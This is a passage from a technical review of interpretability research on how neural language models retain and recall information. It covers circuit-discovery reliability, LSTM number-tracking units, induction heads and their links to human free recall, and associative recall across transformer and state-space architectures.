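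The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 circuits may be larger versions of others, but the interpretations also included different algorithms. In further experiments, the number of valid explanations rose steeply as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, up to four. A language model is far larger but also has far more to learn, so these results do not show how ambiguous its circuits are.

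In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts responsible for verbatim memory in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each input contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model must then predict the sixth. An automated search removed connections between components if resampling them barely changed the output. The researchers repeated the search for words of different frequencies, which produced 75 circuits.

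Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero. Yet in the largest model, two circuits found with different samples of equally common words shared only 38.5% of their combined connections. Circuits found with words from different frequency bands shared slightly less, at 36.6%, a statistically reliable difference. This could suggest that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

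To test whether the connections unique to one frequency band were specialised for it, the researchers added them to the connections found in every band. The added connections improved performance on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The search had apparently selected different connections for each band from an interchangeable set. The same tests did detect specialisation in small transformers trained to use two different rules.

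The exact list of connections in a circuit is thus less trustworthy than the finding that the model has a shared copying mechanism. When scoring a circuit, some studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component, instead of only those the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this more lenient method raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several explanations may be equally good if the goal is only to predict or control a model, but two that describe different algorithms cannot both be right about how the model remembers a word.

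### Stronger tests and benchmarks

Random controls help separate the effect of a particular component from general damage to the model. When Gong replaced the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages, N-back performance fell in almost every case, while doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers had no effect. Each of the 75 copying circuits outperformed 100 random sets of connections of equal size, but the random sets were easy to beat because they did not have to form a connected path.

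Varying the strength of an intervention can reveal damage that an all-or-nothing test would miss. When Gong removed half of the information about the identity of competing letters, the median gain in d′ was 0.60. Removing all of it lowered the gain to 0.46 and was too strong an intervention for one model.

Testing a circuit on new inputs shows whether it covers more than the examples used to find it. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining such tests with others. Patching a circuit should restore the behaviour, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and a simpler replacement should preserve it. These results should also hold for new examples.

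The benchmark *MIB* (2025) scores methods for finding circuits by how faithfully the circuits reproduce a model's behaviour. The best methods either estimated each component's effect mathematically or learned which components to keep. A separate test measures how well methods locate a specific variable in the model's activity, such as the identity of a remembered noun. Methods trained with labelled examples did best on this test. Sparse autoencoders, which break activity into features without labels, did no better than the network's ordinary dimensions.

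*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition based on this benchmark, reports that combining several circuit-finding methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved results. More flexible, nonlinear methods improved the search for variables. Higher scores from these methods require careful interpretation because *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a result that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem in probes that could learn almost any labelling.

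A method that scores well on a benchmark may not work as well for other uses. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes earlier work on causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise. That work found that the layer where causal tracing located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit to change that fact.

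## Number-tracking units in recurrent language models

Lakretz and colleagues looked for where an LSTM stores the subject's number (singular or plural) until it reaches the verb. They used sentences with openings like "The boys near the car", after which a model that matched the verb to the latest noun would wrongly choose "greets" over "greet". Over longer distances, the network relied heavily on two of its 1,300 units.

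### The agreement test

Another group had trained the LSTM to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, without any special training on agreement. Lakretz and colleagues built test sentences from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities the LSTM assigned to the singular and plural verb forms, given the preceding words. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the correct form is more probable, so guessing would score 50%.

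The network scored at least 98.7% when only adverbs separated the subject from the verb. It scored lower when a noun of the opposite number came between them, with 92.0% on openings like "The boys near the car" and 87.2% on openings like "The boy near the cars". The score may be lower for singular subjects because the plural form "greet" is more common than the singular "greets", since it also serves as the infinitive and follows "I" and "you". A network that no longer encodes the subject's number would then tend to predict the plural form.

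### Removing one unit at a time

The researchers set each unit's activity to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Accuracy fell most when they did this to units 776 and 988, both in the second layer. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Opening | Intact network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys | 100% | – | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
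| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |

Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. General damage to the network is an unlikely explanation, because it should affect both kinds of sentence. Removing any other single unit did not consistently bring accuracy on the hard sentences close to chance.

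The units mattered even without a distracting noun. After "The boys openly and deliberately", removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 79.2%. Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy on the singular version from 98.7% to 82%.

### How a unit holds a noun's number

An LSTM unit's new cell value C is f times the old value plus i times the candidate C̃, and the unit outputs o · tanh(C), where f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. The following example is an idealised version of what unit 776 does, with invented figures. The unit represents a plural subject as a negative value, and its cell holds 0.4 from earlier text when the network reads "boys".

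| Word | f | i | C̃ | New value of C | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 · 0.4 + 1 · (−0.9) = −0.9 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 · (−0.9) + 0 · 0.2 = −0.9 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 · (−0.9) + 0 · 0.1 = −0.9 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 · (−0.9) + 0 · 0.7 = −0.9 | 1 |

At "boys", the unit replaces its old value with the new one. The input gate then closes, so "car" cannot change the cell even though its candidate value is very different. After "car", when the network has to predict the verb, the output gate opens and the unit outputs tanh(−0.9), or about −0.72.

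The final layer multiplies this output by a learned weight for each word in the vocabulary. If the weight is −2 for "greet" and 2 for "greets" (also invented values), the unit raises the logit of "greet" by 1.43 and lowers that of "greets" by the same amount. This multiplies the probability of the plural form relative to the singular by about 18.

When the subject is singular, the input gate of unit 776 stays closed and its cell stays near zero. Unit 988 behaves the same way when the subject is plural. This explains why removing either unit harms performance only on sentences whose subject has the number that unit tracks.

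The recorded gate values followed this scheme closely, except that the input gates stayed slightly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "the car doors", in which the second noun determines the number.

### Short-range units

The network still handled number agreement in short sentences when either unit was removed, so it had to be storing number elsewhere too. To look for where, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, excluding units 776 and 988. They then applied the same probe at every other word, using only sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

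They scored the probe by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation of singular and plural subjects, 0.5 for chance and 0 for perfect separation with the labels reversed. The score stayed fairly high until the second "the", then fell to about 0 at the second noun. A score of 0 means that the network's activity still clearly encoded a number, but it was the number of "car" instead of "boys". If the network had lost the number, the score would have been about 0.5. Probes trained on unit 776 or unit 988 alone kept high scores throughout.

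Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units. Removing them reduced accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units did. They did not report the effect on the hard sentences, where the short-range units might lower accuracy. Units 776 and 988 almost always held the correct grammatical number even when the network chose the wrong verb. The researchers suggest that interference from the short-range units caused those errors, but they did not test this.

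### A unit that tracks sentence structure

For unit 776 to work, its input gate must open at the subject and then stay shut until the verb, so the gates need information about the sentence's structure. To find the source of this information, the researchers trained a regression to predict how many grammatical phrases are still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count rises to six at "teachers" and drops to two at "are". This count normally increases with a word's position in the sentence, so they sampled words for which the two were uncorrelated. The regression explained 85% of the variation in the count in new sentences.

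Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights in this regression. Its activity rose between the subject and its verb and dropped immediately afterwards, even when a relative clause placed another verb in between. It also had unusually strong connections to both number units, with positive weights to their forget gates (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight) and negative weights to their input gates (16.2 and 7.2 below). When active, unit 1150 therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which are the settings for holding a value.

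The evidence that the network depends on unit 1150 is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Removing all the syntax units together significantly reduced accuracy on most of the tests with a noun between the subject and the verb. But when the researchers removed each unit individually, including 1150, only the removal of 776 or 988 had an exceptional effect. Other units probably also help to control the gates.

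### Why accuracy scores would not reveal two stores

The intact network was almost perfect on short sentences and less accurate when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. A single store that became less reliable with distance and distraction would produce the same pattern. It could also produce errors that match the latest noun, if a new noun overwrote the old one. Ablation distinguishes a single store from separate short- and long-range mechanisms, since removing unit 776 leaves the network able to handle "The boys greet" but not "The boys near the car greet".

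The measured effect of ablation also depends on the test sentences. On sentences from a natural text corpus, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 lowered it by less than 10%. Lakretz and colleagues point out that this set mixes many types of sentence. Unit 988 is important mainly when the subject is singular and a plural noun intervenes. Suppose, for example, that such sentences made up a tenth of the set. A 33-point drop on them would then lower the average by only 3.3 points. Removing unit 776 causes errors in more types of sentence, including those where both nouns are plural. Researchers who tested only the natural sentences could have concluded that the network had a plural unit but no singular one.

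### Other networks, Italian and gender

The main findings also held in English LSTMs with different random starting weights and training settings. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) extended the work to 20 Italian LSTMs. They ranked each network's units by the effect of removing them individually, then removed the top one, the top two and so on. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals, and every network fell to chance within three.

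In 19 of the 20 networks, units stored the subject's number with the same pattern of gate activity. Seven of these networks used a single unit for both singular and plural, with a negative value for one and a positive value for the other, instead of the separate units found in English. Removing more units pushed accuracy on plural subjects below chance, so the Italian networks defaulted to the singular, whereas the English one seemed to favour the plural.

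The researchers also tested gender, using sentences such as "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy next to the mother is handsome"), where the adjective must be masculine to match "bambino". Removing three units reduced average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. Because there were so few units, the researchers predicted errors on nested sentences, and they then tested this prediction on people as well.

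De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, applied a different method to the original English network. Removing units one at a time can miss units that work together, so their algorithm searched for a small set of units, and values to give them, that would switch the predicted verb between singular and plural while changing other predictions as little as possible.

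The researchers reversed over 99% of the predictions by altering sets of about three units at every word. The algorithm chose units 776, 79 and 498 in all 25 searches, but unit 988 in only 44% of them. The earlier ablations had not singled out units 79 and 498. The method tests only whether units can control the verb when given artificial values, so these units may not store number in normal use. In five retrained networks, changing about five units only at the subject reversed 89% of predictions.

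### Looking for single units in transformers

A transformer can attend directly to "boys" instead of carrying its number forward in a protected cell, but it must retrieve the number from the right noun. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests this in two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. Blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50% in three of four networks. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both routes.

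*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that two larger transformers, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, each have two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. This resembles the LSTM's division between short and long distances, but XLNet used the same mechanism for both.

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) describes the closest thing to a single number unit, neuron 2069 in Google's Gemma 2B. One attention head in the same layer writes the subject's number into the residual stream at the verb position, and the neuron reads this signal. Positive activity promotes "are" and "were", and negative activity promotes "is" and "has". The neuron made the largest contribution in its layer, but neurons in later layers also contributed.

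The head represented number as a direction, a fixed pattern of values across many dimensions of the residual stream, so a number signal can be simple without belonging to any one unit. Adding or subtracting the direction found with English sentences also made Gemma 2B switch Spanish verbs between singular and plural.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a direction encoding grammatical number in six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. He scored how reliably each model favoured plural verbs more after plural subjects than after singular ones, with 0.5 as chance. Scores were at least 0.91 when he kept only this direction at one late layer, and 0.25 or lower when he removed it. In one example, reversing the direction after "The key next to the cabinets" changed the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of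 "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Studies that count individual neurons usually find many more than two. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed about 200 MLP neurons, a tiny fraction of the model's total, to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's agreement behaviour. These counts are not directly comparable with the LSTM result, because a set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour can include many that would have little effect if removed individually.

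Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, searched seven models for units specialised for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, selecting the 1% whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. Silencing these units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average loss varied by model, from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. Some of the units may respond to the grammatical error instead of storing the subject's number. Subject-verb agreement shared more units with other kinds of agreement, such as that between "these" and "boys", than with unrelated phenomena.

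*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller circuit, made up of 18 neurons and one attention head, in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and, like unit 776, are active for plural nouns and nearly inactive for singular ones. The attention head carries information about the subject's number to the verb position, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb.

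The circuit is only part of the mechanism, since a second head carries a weaker number signal. The circuit also works less well when an adverb such as "often" comes just before the verb. In those sentences, copying in the circuit's activity from a sentence with the opposite subject number moved the verb preference only 42% of the way to that sentence's preference, compared with 83% normally.

Yao and colleagues also followed the mechanism through training. The model scored 99.0% on agreement after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end. Over the same period, the number of subject neurons needed to account for at least half of the effect fell from about 555 to 31, and a different attention head became the main carrier. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the three most important heads at the end were never the same three as at step 2,000. Measuring only accuracy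 would have missed this reorganisation, because most of it took place after the model was already choosing the right verb almost every time.

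## Attention heads that find and copy earlier words

To repeat a list of nouns by matching words, a transformer has to find the previous occurrence of the current noun and copy whatever followed it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied small transformers with no MLP blocks and at most two layers of attention. They found that pairs of heads in the two-layer models worked together to perform this lookup, and they named the second head of each pair an induction head.

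### Queries, keys and values

A head's query and keys determine where it attends, and the value vector at each position determines what it copies from there. The head computes all three from the residual stream with separate learned matrices, so it can find a position by one property and copy a different one from it.

Suppose the context is "A B C D", where each letter stands for a word, and a head at D always attends to the previous position. The key at each position has a 1 in the slot for that position, and the query at D is (0, 0, 4, 0). Multiplying the query and a key slot by slot and adding the results gives that position's score, and softmax turns the scores into weights.

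| Word | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Weight | 1.7% | 1.7% | 94.8% | 1.7% |

If the values encode which word is at each position, the head's output is 94.8% of the value for C plus 1.7% of each other value. The head adds this output to the residual stream at D, which now also encodes that C came just before. Real heads do the same with longer vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers.

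### Two ways to find the next word

In the text "A B C D … B", an induction head should lead the model to predict C. It can do this by matching through the key, which researchers call K-composition:

1. At C, a previous-token head like the one above adds the identity of B to the residual stream.
2. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches any position preceded by B.
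3. The key at C matches, because the head computes it from a residual stream that now includes B.
4. The head copies the identity of C to the second B, which raises the logit of C.

The alternative is to match through the query, or Q-composition:

1. At the second B, a duplicate-token head finds the first B and copies its position, which is 2.
2. A later induction head converts this into a query for position 3.
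3. The key at C matches, because C is at position 3.
4. The head copies the identity of C, as before.

The two forms behave identically. The second uses a position, but it starts by matching a word, so it too would work on a list that restarts from the middle.

Both forms need heads in two different layers. In a one-layer model, the key at C contains nothing about B, so no head can pick out C as the word that follows B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by changing the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous key. One-layer models then became much better at using their context, which had not happened with the original architecture, and deeper models improved earlier in training.

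Matching through the query also requires position information that heads can copy. GPT-2 adds this information to the residual stream, but Pythia, Llama, Mistral and Qwen use rotary encoding, which makes position available only when a head calculates its attention scores. The tutorial *Induction heads* notes that these models could match through the query only if they reconstructed position some other way, and reports no known evidence that they do. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed in detail, only matching through the key was significant.

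### Scoring a head

To find induction heads in larger models, researchers give a model a random sequence of N tokens twice and measure how much each head attends to the token it should copy. If a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, the induction score is

I = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

For "A B C D A B C D", N is 4. The score averages the weight from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

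Attending to the right token is not enough, since a head could also lower that token's logit. Researchers therefore use a second measure, based on the matrix that converts an attended token into changes in the logits. If λ stands for the eigenvalues of this matrix, then

copying score = Σλ / Σ|λ|

A copying score near 1 means that attending to a token generally makes it more likely, and a score near −1 means that it generally makes the token less likely. The attention and copying scores can differ greatly. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copied text literally, scoring 0.75 for attention and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which attended to the matching word in a different language during translation, scored 0.85 and 0.20. The same head could thus help with both repeating random tokens and translation.

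### The lag curve

Psychologists distinguish *serial recall*, in which people must repeat a list in order, from *free recall*, in which they can use any order. They summarise free recall with a lag curve, which shows the probability of each lag, the number of positions in the list from one recalled word to the next. Recalling the word at position 6 just after the word at position 5 is a lag of +1, and going back to position 4 instead is a lag of −1.

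When people can recall a list of words in any order, they tend to follow each word with one that was nearby in the list, more often moving forwards than backwards. According to *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, the most common lag is +1, followed by −1, +2 and −2.

A transformer has two counterparts to this curve. One shows how a head distributes its attention around the earlier occurrence of the current word, and the other shows the probability that the model outputs each nearby word next. The two curves can look very different.

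### A model of human recall as a pair of attention heads

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared the attention curves with the context maintenance and retrieval model, an influential account of free recall. In this model, a person's memory contains a context vector t that changes gradually as words arrive:

tᵢ = ρ · tᵢ₋₁ + β · tᵢᴵᴺ

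Here tᵢᴵᴺ is what word i contributes, β sets how much of it enters the context, and ρ sets how much of the old context remains. If each word contributes only its own identity, β is 0.6, ρ is 0.8 and S is the context at the start, the contexts after the first three words are

t₁ = 0.6 A + 0.8 S  
t₂ = 0.48 A + 0.6 B + 0.64 S  
t₃ = 0.384 A + 0.48 B + 0.6 C + 0.512 S

The model associates each word with the context just before it, so C is associated with t₂ and D with t₃. When someone recalls B, both the identity of B and t₁, the context in which B first appeared, can enter the current context. Each cues other words to the extent that it overlaps with their contexts. The last row assumes that a mixture of 20% B's identity and 80% t₁ replaces the current context.

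| Cue | A (lag −1) | C (lag +1) | D (lag +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Context before B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Mixture | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The identity of B cues only later words, because B was not part of the context until it appeared. The old context cues the neighbours on both sides equally. Together, these two cues produce the human order of +1, −1, +2.

Ji-An and colleagues showed that these steps correspond to an induction head that matches through the query. The first step finds the earlier occurrence of a word and retrieves its context, as a duplicate-token head retrieves its position. The second step uses that context to find the next word, as the induction head does.

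Part of this correspondence is exact. The memory model stores its associations in a matrix M by adding tᵢ₋₁fᵢᵀ for each word, where fᵢ is the vector for word i. Given a word f, the matrix returns

M f = Σ tᵢ₋₁ (fᵢ · f)

This is a sum of values (the contexts), each weighted by how well its key (an earlier word) matches the query (the current word). It is mathematically identical to attention without softmax.

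The rest of the comparison is an analogy. Transformers do use softmax, but they assign positions to all words at once instead of updating a context word by word. The comparison also relies on matching through the query, for which there is little evidence in language models. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deep transformers might build up a similar context in the residual stream, but they did not test this.

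Their behavioural comparison is also suggestive but limited. They gave 12 models a list of 100 common words twice and measured each head's average attention score from five words before the earlier occurrence to five words after it. They adjusted the memory model's parameters to fit each head's scores. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. The memory model also fitted a head that mainly attended to the earlier occurrence itself, so a good fit does not show that a head is an induction head.

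More importantly, the researchers fitted the scores before softmax, a step that exaggerates the differences between them. If the scores at lags +1, +2 and −1 are 10, 6 and 5 (invented figures), the curve slopes gently, as it does for people. But after softmax the weights are about 98%, 2% and 1%, so the head copies almost nothing except the next word. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) examined heads chosen for strong attention at lag +1 and found a gradual fall-off after the repeated word but not before it.

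### Are induction heads responsible for learning from context in general?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, as induction heads formed. This period overlaps with the one in which the Pythia models learned to repeat lists of nouns.

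In small models without MLP blocks, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of this advantage. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models, so their evidence for those models was mainly correlational. Ji-An and colleagues later tested GPT-2, several Pythia models and Qwen-7B on ordinary web text. In most of these models, removing the 10% of heads that best fitted the memory model reduced the advantage more than removing random heads did. Ji-An and colleagues caution that some other property of these heads could be responsible, and that the remaining heads may have compensated for some of the damage.

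Another problem is that the measure mixes different abilities. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared it with accuracy on tasks where a model sees ten worked examples and must answer a new case. They studied both induction heads and function vector heads. The output of a function vector head represents the task that the examples illustrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Even when the examples in a prompt are scrambled, adding this output can make a model perform the task.

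Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both measures, but function vector heads had higher induction scores than most other heads. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove some function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt tested removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. On the measure that compares the 500th and 50th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

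The model that Şahin and colleagues trained with little incentive to copy supports this distinction. It had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its advantage on later tokens shrank during training. But it could still infer rules from examples, and it did better than the normal model (22.1% against 15.1%) when the correct answer never appeared among the examples. A model could have copied almost a third of the training tokens from an earlier matching pair, which helps explain why copying affects the average loss so much.

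Induction heads may help other heads develop. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training. They found no heads that changed the other way.

### Recall after a single repeated word

*Temporal Dependencies* tests the narrower claim that induction heads make a model favour the next item in a list. Each prompt listed 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. The researchers recorded the probability of every listed word as the next token and averaged the results over 5,000 random orders, so that associations between words such as "blue" and "sky" would cancel out. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

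Most of the models favoured the word at lag +1, and the curve was otherwise mostly flat. Unlike people, they gave no extra probability to the word just before the repeated one. Base Mistral instead favoured the repeated word itself. The researchers then removed up to 300 heads, starting with those with the highest induction scores, or the same number of random heads from outside the top 300. The table shows the probability of the word at lag +1.

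| Model | 1 induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.42% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 4.30% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.35% | 0.16% | 1.44% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Gemma, base | 6.76% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

In Qwen, removing 100 induction heads reduced the probability of the next word from about 0.004 to 0.0002. The original probability was only about twice the 0.002 expected from guessing evenly among the 500 words. Llama barely favoured the next word even with its heads intact, so there was little effect for their removal to reduce.

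Removing random heads often strengthened the preference for the next word. The researchers suggest that some of these heads normally counteract copying. Another possible explanation, which Olsson and colleagues offered for a similar effect they had seen in small models, is that copying can contribute more when a model's ordinary predictions are damaged. In base Gemma, however, removing random heads eliminated most of the preference, so the similar drop after removing induction heads is weak evidence that those heads play a special role in it.

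The intervention was also broad, removing one hundred heads, or roughly 10–15% of the total in these models. These heads did not form a clearly separate group, since most heads within a model had similar induction scores, which averaged 0.26 in Qwen and 0.50 in instruction-tuned Mistral. Removing the high-scoring heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number from the whole network.

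A second experiment made the task explicit. The prompt alternated lists of 14 letters with exact copies, and the model had to copy the tenth list. Instruction-tuned Llama, which had barely reacted to one repeated word in the first test, gave the correct next letter 98% of the time. Its earlier flat curve therefore did not mean that it had failed to retain the order. A single repeated word may be weak evidence that a list is about to start again.

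Removing 50 induction heads lowered Llama's score to 28%, compared with 90% after removing 50 random heads. For instruction-tuned Qwen, the same removals gave scores of 0% and 100%. This is the strongest evidence in the study that high-scoring heads matter for serial recall. However, in base Llama, removing 25 heads of either kind lowered the score by similar amounts, to 54% for induction heads and 46% for random ones. Removing 100 random heads also reduced instruction-tuned Qwen's score to 0%. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably enough to test.

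According to a summary on the website of Indiana University, where the researchers work, removing random heads only modestly weakens the preference for the next item. That description fits Llama's performance on the letter lists better than it fits most of the results for a single repeated word.

### Copying meaning

Induction heads explain how a model can retain exact words, but a model can also retain the meaning of a passage. To find the heads that copy meanings, Feucht and colleagues used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time should help predict "w". If a head raises the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w", it is probably carrying information about the whole word.

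Concept induction heads tended to attend to the last token of the word to be copied, while token-copying heads attended to its first token. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the concept induction heads made the model worse at translating and at finding synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense tokens.

Disabling 32 token-copying heads made the same model paraphrase. Asked to copy a sentence beginning "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". With 32 such heads disabled, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. These are single examples, but they show models losing some of the exact wording (verbatim memory, in the terms used for people) while keeping most of the meaning (gist memory).

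Patching gives more direct evidence that the concept heads carry a word's meaning. The researchers copied the activity of these heads from a prompt translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian to a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". In a similar experiment, patching function vector heads changed the output language but not the word, so these heads supplied the task.

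### Recovering when something occurred

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models a complete detective novel and asked which of two 50-word passages came first. The models were at least 70% accurate when the passages were far apart, but much less reliable when they were close together. People who had recently read the book showed the same pattern.

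Shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences disrupted the story but made no significant difference to the models' accuracy, which suggests that they weren't inferring the order of passages from the plot. Pink and colleagues found an attention head that recovered a one-dimensional signal of where each passage had originally appeared, and the models relied on this signal to judge the order.

This head does something like the first step of the context maintenance and retrieval model, in that it uses repeated material to recover information about the original occasion. The signal did not depend on rotary encoding, so these models contain position information that a head can copy. Matching through the query requires such information. However, the task was to compare two positions, so the result does not show that Llama uses this information to predict the next word.

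## Recall in models with different architectures

Pretrained models with different architectures often differ in size and training text as well, so it can be hard to tell why one recalls better than another. Researchers therefore also train small models from scratch on the same artificial data. If the data pair items at random, the weights cannot supply the answers. A common task of this kind is associative recall:

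A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The letters are keys and the digits are values. When C appears again, the model must give the value that followed it.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained two-layer models of seven architectures on sequences of 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. One was an ordinary transformer. The other six replace standard attention with operations that need less computation, and the researchers call them all state-space models.

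They used activation patching to find where each model linked a key to its value. They replaced the first C in the sequence with another key, so that nothing connected C to 3. They then restored the original activity at one position just before the second layer. If restoring it at the 3 brings back the answer, the first layer has already stored information about C there. If restoring it at the final C brings it back, the first layer has already found the answer. The table gives the probability of the right answer for the widest models.

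| Model | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 85% |
| Hyena | 30% | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| BaseConv | 9% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| H3 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The transformer and Based store the link at the value and look it up in the second layer, as a previous-token head and an induction head do together. Mamba and DeltaNet do the whole task in the first layer. Tests of one-layer versions confirmed the difference. Mamba chose the right answer 96% of the time, slightly more often than with two layers, while the transformer and Based failed. Based scored 99% with two layers, close to one-layer Mamba's 96%, so accuracy alone would barely show that the two models work differently.

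### How Mamba links a key to its value

Each Mamba layer applies a short convolution before its recurrent step, mixing the activity at each position with that of the three before it. When Arora and colleagues removed this convolution or limited it to the current position, Mamba failed to learn the task, but it succeeded when the convolution also covered the previous position.

They then restored activity at the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the information about a key had moved to the *next* key. In "C 3 F", the convolution at F covers both C and 3, so it can pass them to the recurrent state together. The researchers therefore concluded that Mamba does use a form of induction, with both steps inside one layer.

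Other studies give conflicting results on whether Mamba needs the convolution. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found that a simplified Mamba recalled almost perfectly with a two-position convolution and failed completely without it. But Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, removed the convolution from a one-layer Mamba and still got 98%. The studies used different training procedures, and the reason for the conflict is unclear.

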